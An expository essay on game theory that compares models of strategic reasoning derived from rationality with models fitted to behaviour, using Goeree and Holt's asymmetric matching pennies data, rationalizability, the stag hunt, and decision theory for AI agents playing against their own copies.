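# Should models of strategic reasoning be derived from rationality or fitted to behaviour?

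## What a model of strategic reasoning is and what it is used for

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. Chess is a familiar example, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* adds elections, wage bargaining, market transactions and arms races. To draw definite conclusions about such a situation, an analyst needs an account of how the participants choose. A model of strategic reasoning takes a description of the situation and returns what each participant will do, or the probability of each possible action.

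There are two traditions for building models of strategic reasoning. Theorists derive normative models from assumptions about rationality to describe how a rational agent would or should choose. Researchers choose the form or parameters of empirical models, also called fitted models, to match observed behaviour. The two kinds of model give similar answers for many games but very different answers for some very simple ones.

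Wright and Leyton-Brown (2020), in *A Formal Separation Between Strategic and Nonstrategic Behavior*, propose a minimal test for whether behaviour is strategic. An agent's behaviour passes if it shows some concern for the agent's own payoffs and if, in at least some games, it would change when only the other agents' payoffs changed. Someone who picks uniformly at random, regardless of the payoffs, fails the test.

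### Games, beliefs and equilibrium

A game in its simplest form has a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player at every combination of actions. All players choose at once. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player values an outcome, and the outcome can be money, winning, or a feeling such as guilt. Experimenters usually simplify by treating the money as the payoff.

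In ordinary matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each show one side of a coin. Row wins a penny from Column if the sides match, and Column wins a penny from Row if they differ. Row cannot see Column's coin before choosing, so Row has to act on a belief, which is a probability for each of Column's possible actions. Suppose Row believes that Column will show heads with probability 0.7. An action's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For heads it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4 pennies, and for tails it is −0.4 pennies. Heads is therefore Row's best response, the action with the highest expected payoff given the belief.

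The hard part is explaining where the 0.7 comes from. Column also has beliefs about Row. If each thinks the other is rational, Row's belief must account for Column's belief about Row, then for Column's belief about Row's belief about Column, and so on indefinitely. The Nash equilibrium avoids this regress by requiring the players' strategies and beliefs to be consistent. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player could gain by changing strategy alone. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, distinguish its assumption that players choose without error from its assumption that their beliefs match what the others do. The best-known fitted models relax one or both of these assumptions.

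No pair of fixed actions is an equilibrium of matching pennies, because the loser would always have done better by showing the other side of the coin. The game has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, where players choose at random with set probabilities. If both players show heads half the time, each has an expected payoff of zero whichever side they show, so neither has a reason to change. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

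There is less agreement about what the probabilities refer to. *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2001) allows two readings. Players may follow probabilistic rules, or the probabilities may describe how unsure each player is about the opponent, in which case nobody needs to randomise. The algebra is the same either way, but the reading affects what counts as evidence against an equilibrium.

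Some games also have several equilibria. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a deer only if both go after it, while either can catch a hare alone. The game has one equilibrium in which both hunt deer and another in which both hunt hare, and the definition of equilibrium gives no reason to expect one over the other.

### Three uses and two choices

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks both what a hunter who has lost sight of her companion should do and what she will do. These are different questions, and people build models of strategic reasoning for at least three purposes.

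The first use is to predict how often players will take each action. An outside observer judges the model by whether those predicted frequencies are correct. Van Damme describes behavioural game theory, which borrows from psychology, as an attempt to better answer the question of how humans play.

An adviser has the narrower aim of helping one player do well. To do this, the adviser forecasts what the other players will do and finds a best response or, if no forecast is reliable, looks for a strategy that opponents cannot exploit. The adviser's model can describe the client badly as long as it predicts the opponents well.

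The third use is designing the rules under which others will play. A regulator choosing the format of an auction for radio licences, or a tax authority setting the fine for evasion, needs to know how behaviour will change when the payoffs change, often under rules that nobody has tried yet.

Whatever the purpose, the modeller has to specify the form of the model and where its parameters come from. The form is the mathematical rule. Wright and Leyton-Brown define a behavioural model as a function that assigns to any game a probability for each of one agent's actions. The parameters are the numbers that the rule leaves open. Quantal response, for instance, is a noisy best response in which a player picks better actions more often. Its precision parameter, λ, sets how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. At λ = 0 the player chooses uniformly at random, and as λ grows the choices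 approach exact best responses. To fit λ, a researcher looks for the value that makes the observed choices most likely. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2010) set the parameters of the models they compared in *Beyond Equilibrium* this way.

So a single model can be partly derived and partly fitted, with a form that comes from an idea about reasoning and a number that comes from data. Even the Nash equilibrium needs additions before it can be used to predict behaviour. It often gives an action probability zero, so a single player who takes that action would rule the model out, and when a game has several equilibria, someone has to choose among them. Wright and Leyton-Brown built two versions to deal with these problems, both with an adjustable probability of error. One averaged all the equilibria of a game, and the other used whichever equilibrium fitted best.

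### Asymmetric matching pennies

Goeree and Holt devised a variant of matching pennies in which human behaviour differs from the normative model about as much as it can. Row chooses Top or Bottom and Column chooses Left or Right. The payoffs are in cents, with Row's first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 320, 40 | 40, 80 |
| **Bottom** | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

Row does well at Top-Left and Bottom-Right, and Column does well at the other two outcomes. No pair of fixed actions is stable, so any equilibrium has to be mixed. From Top-Left, Column would move to Right; from Top-Right, Row would move to Bottom; from Bottom-Right, Column would move to Left; and from Bottom-Left, Row would move back to Top.

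A player is willing to mix only if both actions have the same expected payoff, since otherwise the better one would be the only best response. Let *p* be the probability that Row plays Top. Column then expects:

- from Left, 40*p* + 80(1 − *p*) = 80 − 40*p*
- from Right, 80*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 40 + 40*p*

These are equal when *p* = 1/2. Now let *q* be the probability that Column plays Left. Row expects:

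- from Top, 320*q* + 40(1 − *q*) = 40 + 280*q*
- from Bottom, 40*q* + 80(1 − *q*) = 80 − 40*q*

These are equal when 320*q* = 40, so *q* = 1/8. In equilibrium Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left one time in eight. Row expects 75 cents and Column expects 60.

Row's prize of 320 affects only Column's probability. Row's probability depends on Column's expected payoffs, which do not include that prize. If *x* is Row's prize at Top-Left, Column's probability is *q* = 40/*x*, while Row's probability *p* stays at 1/2 for any *x* above 40. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, writes the game in a similar general form and states the underlying principle that a player's equilibrium mix is set by the opponent's incentives, not the player's own.

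When the prize goes up from 80 to 320 cents, Row is tempted towards Top. But if Row played Top even slightly more than half the time, Column's best response would be to play Right every time, and Row would never collect the prize. Play is stable only if Column plays Left so rarely that the larger prize is worth no more in expectation than the smaller one was. That means playing Left one time in eight, because a one-in-eight chance of 320 cents is worth 40 cents in expectation, the same as a half chance of 80 cents.

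Goeree and Holt point out that the prediction for Row holds even if the players are risk-averse. Column can receive only 40 or 80, so any Column player who prefers more money to less is indifferent at exactly *p* = 1/2. The prediction of 1/8 for Column is less secure because it assumes that Row values 320 cents at four times 80. A risk-averse Row player would be indifferent between Top and Bottom only if Column played Left somewhat more often.

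### How people played it

Goeree and Holt recruited students from undergraduate economics classes at the University of Virginia, randomly matched 50 of them, 25 in each role, and had them play once for cash. Playing only once gave the students no reason to build a reputation or return a favour, but also no chance to learn. The experiment had three versions, which differed only in Row's prize at Top-Left. The equilibrium percentages in the table follow from *q* = 40/*x*.

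| Row's prize (cents) | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

With the 320-cent prize, 24 of the 25 Row players chose Top. If 25 people chose by tossing fair coins, 24 or more would choose Top less than once in a million tries. When the prize fell to 44 cents, nearly everyone in the same role chose the other option. An own-payoff effect like this is a change in a player's behaviour after a change in that player's own payoffs, where equilibrium predicts none. A designer who relied on the equilibrium when raising the prize from 80 to 320 cents would have expected the share of players choosing Top to stay the same, but it would have doubled.

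The Column players, by contrast, chose in nearly the predicted proportions. Sixteen percent chose Left and 84 percent chose Right, compared with a prediction of 12.5 and 87.5, a difference of about one person among 25 players. This does not show that they were in equilibrium, because they had a strong reason to choose Right that had nothing to do with keeping Row indifferent. Row players chose Top 96 percent of the time, which gave Right an expected payoff of 78.4 cents and Left only 41.6. Goeree and Holt infer that the Column players anticipated what Row would do.

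The Row players were not obviously foolish either. With Left at 16 percent, Top was worth 84.8 cents on average and Bottom 73.6, so most of them chose the better action. That result depends on very few people, since Bottom would have come out slightly ahead if three Column players had chosen Left instead of four. Top paid more because a handful of Column players took the action that was worse for them, and a model with no room for error cannot represent that choice as a mistake. Most Row players also chose the better action in the 44-cent version, where Bottom was worth 48 cents and Top 43.2.

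The good fit in the symmetric version is weaker evidence for equilibrium than it looks, since people who ignored the payoffs and picked at random would also split about evenly. Inexperience does not seem to fully explain the other two results. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Jack Ochs on a game with a similar asymmetry, in which Row players still chose Top well over half the time after as many as 50 rounds. In Goeree and Holt's own ten-round version, the effect shrank but did not disappear. Foster also found the pattern in language models.

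Whether these results refute the Nash equilibrium depends on what the equilibrium is for, and game theorists disagree about that. Goeree and Holt treat it as a prediction and conclude that in this game it works "only by coincidence", when the payoffs are symmetric. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, sees game theory as an abstract inquiry into the concepts that people use in social reasoning, "not as an attempt to predict behavior". On that view, the 24 students who chose Top don't refute the equilibrium. Reading mixed strategies as beliefs also partly defends it, since a Row player who is indifferent does nothing wrong by choosing Top. But the forecast still fails, because a Column player who put the chance of Top at one half would have been badly wrong about the Row players. Rubinstein's position is coherent, but only someone who makes no forecasts can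 hold it. An economist who uses equilibrium to work out how bidders will respond to a new auction format is predicting behaviour, and so is an adviser who tells Column to expect Top half the time. For both of them, the equilibrium failed when 96 percent of Row players chose Top, and to keep using it they need evidence that their own players will behave differently from Goeree and Holt's.

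## The case for deriving the model from rationality

Economists who derive their models from rationality know that people make mistakes. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, concedes that experiments regularly find behaviour that is inconsistent with perfect rationality. He assumes rationality anyway, partly because he thinks nobody has built an accurate and workable theory of human foolishness, and partly because he expects people to come closer to rationality in the long run when the stakes are high. The first reason dates from 1999 and becomes weaker as fitted models improve.

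Myerson's main reason is that economists often use the model to find out whether an institution, such as an auction or a court, has a flaw. If the people in the model are foolish and the outcome is bad, nobody can tell whether to reform the institution or educate the people. If they understand their situation and pursue their own welfare, and the outcome is still bad, the rules are at fault. This gives a regulator a good reason to reject rules that fail even with rational players, but a weaker reason to accept rules that work only with rational players, since the actual bidders may behave like Goeree and Holt's students. Myerson does not claim that equilibrium should be the only basis for judging institutions.

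### The publicity argument

Myerson also holds that any prediction of how intelligent, rational people will play must be a Nash equilibrium. The reasoning predates Nash's definition. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, trace it to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose 1944 book brought game theory to economists. They imagined game theorists advising every player in a game and all giving the same advice. In his 1950 thesis, Nash asked the related question of what a "rational" prediction of rational play would be. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994), in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, note that he discussed this in none of his other publications.

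Suppose a theory names one strategy for each player, and everyone knows the theory and expects the others to follow it. If a player's strategy is not a best response to the others, a rational player will gain by departing from it, and the theory will be wrong about that player. The theory can be right about everyone only if each strategy is a best response to the others, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) describes this as an announcement test, which the strategies pass if nobody would want to reconsider after all the players announced them at once.

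Goeree and Holt's data fail this test. Suppose an economist publishes the frequencies from the 320-cent game, 96 percent Top and 16 percent Left, as a forecast for the next group of students. Column players who believe it will all choose Right. Row players who see this coming will switch to Bottom, which now pays 80 cents against 40 for Top. The forecast will then be badly wrong, even though it was accurate for students who hadn't read it. Publishing the equilibrium forecast, 50 percent Top and 12.5 percent Left, would give nobody a reason to switch, although it would give nobody a positive reason to stay either, because every player would be indifferent.

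The argument is valid, but it applies only where there is a theory that everyone knows. Hillas and Kohlberg say explicitly that it assumes an established way to play, which the students in Virginia didn't have. It also doesn't apply to advice given to one player in private. Telling a Column player to expect Top 96 percent of the time, and to choose Right, is excellent advice as long as the Row players don't hear it. Holt and Roth accordingly make the point about advice given to all the players in a game.

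### What rationality implies without a shared theory

Without a published theory, the players know only the game and one another's rationality. Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, and Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, independently worked out what follows in this case, and both arrived at the concept of rationalizability. Bernheim assumed that players treat their opponents' choices as uncertain events, that they maximise expected payoff given their beliefs, and that this rationality is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A strategy is rationalizable if a player can defend it with a belief about the opponent's choice, defend that belief with a further belief that makes the opponent's choice rational, and continue this way without end.

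To find the rationalizable strategies, an analyst deletes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief about how the others will play. Those deletions rule out some beliefs, so other strategies may no longer be best responses, and the analyst repeats the step until no more strategies can be deleted.

In some games, the agents' choices follow entirely from their rationality and their beliefs about each other's rationality. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that each supply half of a service and choose a quality level from 0 to 7. Each agent receives the lower of the two levels as its payoff. The agent that chose the lower level gets a bonus of 4, and if the levels are equal, each gets a bonus of 2. If both choose 7, each receives 9, but 7 is never a best response. If the opponent might choose 7, then 6 is a better choice, because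 it gives 10 instead of 9 against a 7, 8 instead of 6 against a 6, and the same against anything lower. If the highest level the opponent might choose is below 7, matching that level is better than choosing 7. So a rational agent never chooses 7. A rational agent that knows this about its opponent never chooses 6, by the same reasoning, and after seven rounds only 0 is left, with a payoff of 2 each. Each further round requires one more layer of belief about the other agent's rationality.

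In matching pennies the procedure deletes nothing. Row can choose Top because she expects Left. She can expect Left if she thinks Column expects Bottom, and Column can expect Bottom if Column thinks Row expects Right. Row can expect Right if she thinks Column expects Top, which is where the chain began. The chain includes all four actions, so all four are rationalizable. The 24 students who chose Top may therefore have been rational and convinced that everyone else was too, so their choices are not evidence against rationality. The same would be true if 24 students had chosen Bottom.

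Bernheim concluded that the Nash hypothesis comes from restrictions on what players expect, and that whether those restrictions are plausible depends on the game. In one of his examples, the only equilibrium gives each player a payoff of 3, but players who avoid it and try to outguess each other, with equal chances of success, expect 3.5 each. Rationalizability often excludes little, which is a problem for forecasters, and Hillas and Kohlberg call its results "rather weak".

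### What equilibrium needs in addition

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) set out what else the players would have to know. They treat a mixed strategy as one player's belief about what another will do, which they call a conjecture. In their sense, a player knows something if they give it probability 1. Something is mutually known if every player knows it, whether or not they know that the others do.

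For two players, their theorem has three conditions:

- Both players know both payoff functions.
- Both players know that both are rational.
- Both players know both conjectures.

If all three hold, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. Column knows Row's payoffs, knows that Row is rational, and knows Row's conjecture about Column. So any action that Column thinks Row might take must be a best response to Row's conjecture. The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, as the definition of equilibrium requires.

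With three or more players, conditions like these are not enough. Two players may disagree about a third, and Aumann and Brandenburger give an example in which the players agree but their conjectures still do not form an equilibrium. For these games they require the conjectures to be common knowledge and the players to have a common prior, which means that the players' probabilities differ only because their information differs. They show by examples that none of the conditions can be dropped.

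The condition that matters most is knowledge of the conjectures. Goeree and Holt's students were strangers playing once, and their choices suggest that they lacked this knowledge. Leaving aside players who were exactly indifferent, a rational Column player chooses Right only if he thinks Top is more likely than Bottom. A Row player who knew he thought this would be certain that he would choose Right, so she would choose Bottom. But nearly all the Row players chose Top, which is rational only if they thought Left had more than a one-in-eight chance. So if these students were rational and understood the payoffs, at least some of them were mistaken or ignorant about what the others believed.

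Defenders of equilibrium have proposed several ways for players to come to know each other's beliefs. Players might talk beforehand and reach an unenforceable agreement. Bernheim accepts that it would then be natural to expect an equilibrium agreement, although a player could still rationally doubt it. Players with the same information might also form the same beliefs, a view that Hillas and Kohlberg trace to John Harsanyi, who defended a normative account of beliefs about opponents against Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey. Mailath (1998) finds many of the traditional justifications unconvincing and thinks that applying game theory without a justification is problematic. His worry is fair, but players may still reach equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for equilibrium, and they note that players can "blunder into" one without knowing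 much of anything.

### A guarantee that needs no belief

In two-player zero-sum games, where whatever one player wins the other loses, a strategy can be derived in a way that avoids the problem of beliefs. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in such a game has a strategy, usually a mixed one, that guarantees at least a particular expected payoff whatever the opponent does. It is called the maximin strategy because it makes the player's worst case as good as possible.

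Suppose Column pays Row 3 pennies if both show heads and 1 penny if both show tails, and Row pays Column 2 pennies if the sides differ. The game looks fair, since the two prizes for Row average 2. Let Row show heads with probability *p*. Row then expects:

- if Column shows heads, 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 2
- if Column shows tails, −2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 − 3*p*

These are equal at *p* = 3/8, where both come to −1/8. By showing heads three times in eight, Row limits its average loss to at most an eighth of a penny per round. A similar calculation shows that Column, by also showing heads three times in eight, guarantees an average gain of at least an eighth of a penny. Because the two guarantees are equal, Row cannot expect to do better against a competent opponent, and the game slightly favours Column.

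Row can use this strategy without any view about Column's rationality, beliefs or habits. Which equilibrium to expect also matters little, because all equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game give the players the same expected payoffs, as Nash (1950) observed in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*. No other result in this tradition supports such firm advice to a single player. But following it can cost Row money. If Column shows heads half the time, the maximin strategy still loses an eighth of a penny per round on average, while always showing heads would gain half a penny.

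Outside zero-sum games, a player can still compute the strategy that guarantees the highest expected payoff, but it may differ from the equilibrium strategy. In the 320-cent game, Row's expected payoff is 40 + 280*p* if Column plays Left and 80 − 40*p* if Column plays Right, where *p* is now the probability of Top. These are equal at *p* = 1/8, and Row then averages 75 cents whatever Column does. Row also expects 75 cents in equilibrium, where she plays Top half the time, but she would average only 60 with that strategy if Column always chose Right. An adviser who has no forecast of Column's behaviour should therefore tell Row to play Top one time in eight, rather than half the time as in equilibrium. An adviser who had Goeree and Holt's data would tell her to play Top every time, for an expected 84.8 cents.

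### Several equilibria and no rule for choosing

The publicity argument excludes theories that are not equilibria. When several equilibria remain, it is no help in choosing among them. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a version of the stag hunt with these payoffs:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 7 |
| **Hare** | 7, 0 | 8, 8 |

Both hunters do best if they both go for the stag. If a hunter thinks the other will do so with probability *x*, stag is worth 9*x* and hare is worth 7*x* + 8(1 − *x*) = 8 − *x*, so stag is better only if *x* is above 0.8. A rational hunter will therefore take the hare if she is 75 percent sure of her companion and go for the stag if she is 85 percent sure. In a third equilibrium, each hunter goes for the stag with probability exactly 0.8 and expects 7.2, which is less than in either of the other two. An announcement of any of the three would pass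 Holt and Roth's test. Hillas and Kohlberg say that the more likely outcome depends on whether players in general tend to play safe or to coordinate on the better result. That tendency cannot be worked out from the payoffs.

Theorists have tried to reduce the number of equilibria by making the definition stricter. Reinhard Selten, the third winner of the 1994 prize, showed that some Nash equilibria contain irrational strategies, such as threats that nobody would carry out, and proposed definitions that exclude them. These definitions are useful in games with several moves, but both equilibria of the stag hunt satisfy them, because a hunter who alone departs from all-stag or all-hare does strictly worse.

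Bernheim doubted that any such technique could establish by reason alone which equilibrium players will choose. In an example he took from the economist Thomas Schelling, two people have to meet in New York without having arranged a place. Two natives tend to go to Grand Central Station, and two tourists to the Empire State Building. If a native has to meet a tourist and each knows the other's habit, the native has no obvious place to go. Bernheim thought that even a method that always picked out one equilibrium would be a psychological hypothesis, and would predict well only if real players already found its choice obvious.

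Repetition makes the problem worse. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With Conitzer and Oesterheld's payoffs, both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. If the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Suppose instead that the players repeat it forever and value each round at γ times the one before. If both follow the rule of cooperating until someone defects and defecting from then on, cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) to each. A player who defects gets 4 at once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + γ/(1 − γ), so cooperation is at least as good whenever γ is 1/3 or more. But defecting in every round is still an equilibrium, and results known as folk theorems show that there is a vast range of others in between, so knowing that the players are rational and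 patient is not enough to predict whether they will cooperate.

An analyst can let data choose the equilibrium, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did, but the model is then partly a fitted one.

### Copies and rival theories of rational choice

Philosophers disagree about what makes a choice rational, though every argument so far has relied on a settled definition. Conitzer and Oesterheld show that this disagreement matters for software. They imagine an AI system that plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, or against an agent trained by the same algorithm on similar data.

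According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its action causes. The copy's choice is causally independent of the agent's, and defecting yields 4 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects, so the agent should defect. In evidential decision theory, the agent also treats its own choice as evidence about the copy's. Suppose the two choices match with probability *r*, whichever action the agent takes. Then the agent expects 3*r* from cooperating and *r* + 4(1 − *r*) = 4 − 3*r* from defecting, so cooperation is better whenever *r* is above 2/3. An exact copy whose program contains no randomness always matches, so the agent expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

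The difference grows with the number of players. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Foundations of rational agency*, part of a research agenda on cooperation between advanced AI systems, includes a case based on Douglas Hofstadter's writing. Twenty people, all selected for their skill at this kind of reasoning, each send in one letter, C or D. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Whatever the others do, D leaves the sender $5 better off than C would. But if all twenty reason alike and send the same letter, each gets $5 if they send D and $38 if they send C.

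This disagreement also affects the publicity argument, which assumes that a player can gain by departing from the theory while everyone else stays put. When a program facing its exact copy departs from the theory, the copy departs too. Aumann and Brandenburger's definition of rationality has the same feature as the publicity argument, since it compares all of a player's actions against one fixed conjecture about the others. Someone who rejects causal decision theory can therefore reject the claim that rational copies must defect. Deriving the model from rationality will not settle this dispute, because the dispute is about what rationality is. It hardly matters for most human games, since people rarely meet opponents whose choices are so closely tied to their own, but it may matter a good deal for software, which is routinely copied.

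One response is to analyse the choices of the people who write the programs. Suppose Alice and Bob each submit a program that can read the other's code before it chooses. A program that cooperates only if the other program is identical to itself, and defects otherwise, is in equilibrium with a copy of itself, because if Alice submits anything else, Bob's program will defect. Ordinary game theory is enough to analyse this case, because Alice and Bob choose their programs independently. But changing a single character in one program ends the cooperation. A more robust program cooperates with probability 1 percent and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. Two such programs simulate each other in a chain that eventually stops, and both cooperate. But two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium, so the problem of equilibrium selection returns. Conitzer and Oesterheld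 acknowledge that the approach also requires the designers to be rational and leaves open how the program itself should reason.

### Deriving behaviour from the cost of thinking

A perfectly rational player also knows every consequence of what it knows, and no real player does. Wright and Leyton-Brown remark that nobody knows the equilibrium strategy for chess, although the rules determine it. One way to keep the derivation without assuming unlimited computation is to count the effort of thinking against a player's payoff, and then ask what a player who chose well would do.

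Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, use a version of this idea from information theory. A player starts with a default distribution *q*, the probabilities with which it would act if it did no thinking. It can move to a better distribution *p*, but the further *p* is from *q*, the more processing this takes. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over actions of *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)), which is zero when *p* equals *q* and positive otherwise. If *u*(*a*) is the expected payoff of action *a*, the player chooses *p* to maximise

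Σ *p*(*a*)*u*(*a*) − (1/β) Σ *p*(*a*) log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)).

The parameter β says how cheap processing is. To solve the problem, add a multiplier μ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and set the derivative with respect to each *p*(*a*) to zero:

*u*(*a*) − (1/β)[log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)) + 1] − μ = 0.

Rearranging gives log(*p*(*a*)/*q*(*a*)) = β*u*(*a*) plus a constant that is the same for every action. Therefore

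*p*(*a*) = *q*(*a*)e^(β*u*(*a*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the sum of *q*(*a*)e^(β*u*(*a*)) over all the actions. The objective is concave in *p*, so this is the only maximum. At β = 0 the player stays with the default, and as β grows the player approaches an exact best response. If *q* is uniform it cancels out, and the formula is the standard form of quantal response with λ = β.

This derivation is a strength of the derived approach because it shows that quantal response, which can look like a curve researchers chose because it fits, follows from maximisation under a cost. Before anyone measures anything, it also implies that better actions are more likely relative to their default probability, and that a higher prize at Top-Left makes Row choose Top more often for any given belief about Column. Goeree and Holt found this second effect, known as the own-payoff effect.

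The derivation does not determine the value of β, however. β describes a particular kind of player in a particular setting, so a researcher has to estimate it from choices. In the 320-cent game, Top was worth 84.8 cents to Row and Bottom 73.6. With a uniform default and payoffs in cents, the formula predicts that Row chooses Top 53 percent of the time if β is 0.01, 75 percent if β is 0.1, and 97 percent if β is 0.3. Each is optimal for a player with the corresponding cost of thinking. The value of β also depends on the units, and stating the payoffs in dollars would multiply it by a hundred.

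The default *q* must also be fixed in advance, usually as uniform, or the theory excludes nothing. For any one game, if no action has probability zero, a modeller who is free to choose *q* can reproduce any behaviour by making *q* proportional to *p*(*a*)e^(−β*u*(*a*)). The divergence is also only one possible measure of effort, and another measure would give another formula. Evans and Prokopenko see it as an advantage that information theory lets them assume limits on thinking without saying where the limits come from. That suits an economist who wants a compact model, but it leaves the theory with no independent way to find β.

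Their own model extends the idea to reasoning about other players. Each further step of "what does she think I think" gets a smaller processing budget, and a second parameter, γ, sets how quickly the budget shrinks. When β is unlimited and γ = 1, the model reduces to equilibrium. In all other cases, they fit both parameters.

Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta use costs to explain how many steps of reasoning a player takes. As Evans and Prokopenko summarise their account, a player compares the improvement in payoff from one more step with the cost of that step, and stops when the step is no longer worth it. In the service-quality game, a player who begins by supposing that the other will choose 7 gains 1 by answering with 6, another 1 by answering 6 with 5, and so on down. If the first four steps cost 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, the player takes three steps and chooses 4. If all the payoffs were ten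 times as large and the costs stayed the same, every step would be worth taking, and the player would choose 0.

Alaoui and Penta also separate how far a player can reason from how far she thinks her opponent will. A player who could reason all the way to 0 but expects her opponent to stop at 4 should choose 3. The theory can therefore explain why the same person might reason deeply in one game and shallowly in another, and it implies that raising the stakes should not make anyone reason less. How much more people will reason depends on the effort each step takes, which Alaoui and Penta estimate from players' behaviour.

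## The case for treating the opponent's behaviour as an empirical question

Most of the derivations above leave something to observation, such as which equilibrium the players will choose, how sensitive they are to payoffs, or how many steps they reason. In 1982 Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey argued that a player should treat the opponent's behaviour as an empirical question from the start. On their view an opponent's move is an uncertain event like any other, so a player should estimate its probability from the evidence and then choose the best action given that estimate.

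### The dispute in *Management Science*

*Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (Kadane and Larkey, 1982; reprinted in Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) treats a probability as one person's degree of belief. It opens with a passage from von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. There, von Neumann and Morgenstern set that interpretation aside and insist on probability as "frequency in the long run", because they wanted to use it to build a numerical measure of utility. The choice matters when two strangers play a game once, because Column has no long-run frequency to consult but can still have a degree of belief about what Row will do.

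Levi (1998), in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, argues that a rational player maximises expected utility given the probabilities she assigns to the others' moves. Bayesian rationality, the theory of how degrees of belief should fit together and respond to evidence, has no norm for arriving at those probabilities. Levi treats whether the others are rational, whether they think she is, and what they want as questions of fact, which she should answer using all the information she has about how they behave. Every player can meet these requirements without the outcome being a Nash equilibrium or satisfying any other solution concept, meaning a rule that picks out certain ways of playing a game as rational. Morris DeGroot and Kadane reached a similar conclusion in 1983 for games with several moves. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) summarise it as showing that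 the players' optimal strategies need not form an equilibrium, and that neither player has to know the other's optimal choices.

Kadane and Larkey also thought that several standard distinctions between games lose their importance. A player who maximises expected utility against a belief does the same calculation whether she has one opponent or ten, and whether or not the game is zero-sum. The difference between playing once and playing repeatedly becomes more important, presumably because earlier rounds are evidence about later ones. They were too quick to dismiss the distinction between zero-sum and other games. In a zero-sum game, the maximin strategy requires no belief about the opponent, so the distinction matters a good deal to a player who has no forecast she trusts.

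Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that solution concepts describe what it means to act rationally when all the players expect each other to act rationally. He argued that rejecting these concepts discards important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. He also argued, more modestly, that even when the players do not expect complete rationality, normative theory can help them form reasonable expectations about each other. Kadane and Larkey answered in the same issue, and Harsanyi published a rejoinder.

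Others joined the debate the following year. *Note—On Choosing Between Rev. Bayes and Prof. Von Neumann* (1983) describes the two approaches as "virtually first cousins" whose differences still matter to managers. Roth and Schoumaker (1983), in *Note—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, brought empirical results into the discussion. Rothkopf (1983), in *Note—Modeling Semirational Competitive Behavior*, focused mainly on bidding and proposed a compromise that neither side had offered, in which models have competitors respond partly to a rational analysis of their situation and partly to other factors.

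Kadane and Larkey (1983) returned to the subject in *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, which was published with a comment by Shubik (1983). They complained that researchers often confuse normative statements about decisions with positive ones, which describe how people behave, and that poor validation of models keeps the confusion going. In matching pennies, "Row plays Top half the time" can be a forecast, which Goeree and Holt's data refute, or part of a definition of rational play, which no data could refute. Someone who switches between these readings when the results come in can never be proved wrong, but also gives Column no reliable forecast of Row's play.

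### What Column should believe

In the 320-cent game, Column's expected payoffs are 80 − 40*p* from Left and 40 + 40*p* from Right, where *p* is now the probability he assigns to Row playing Top.

| Column's belief about Top | Left (cents) | Right (cents) | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, the equilibrium | 60 | 60 | either |
| 96%, as observed | 41.6 | 78.4 | Right |

If Column holds the equilibrium belief about Row, he has no reason to prefer either action and could choose Left every time. Against Row players like the Virginia students, that would earn him 41.6 cents a game when he could earn 78.4. Playing the equilibrium strategy, Left one time in eight, would earn him an average of 73.8 cents, only 4.6 below the best he could do. Column therefore does fairly well with the equilibrium strategy in this game, even though the equilibrium belief about Row is badly wrong.

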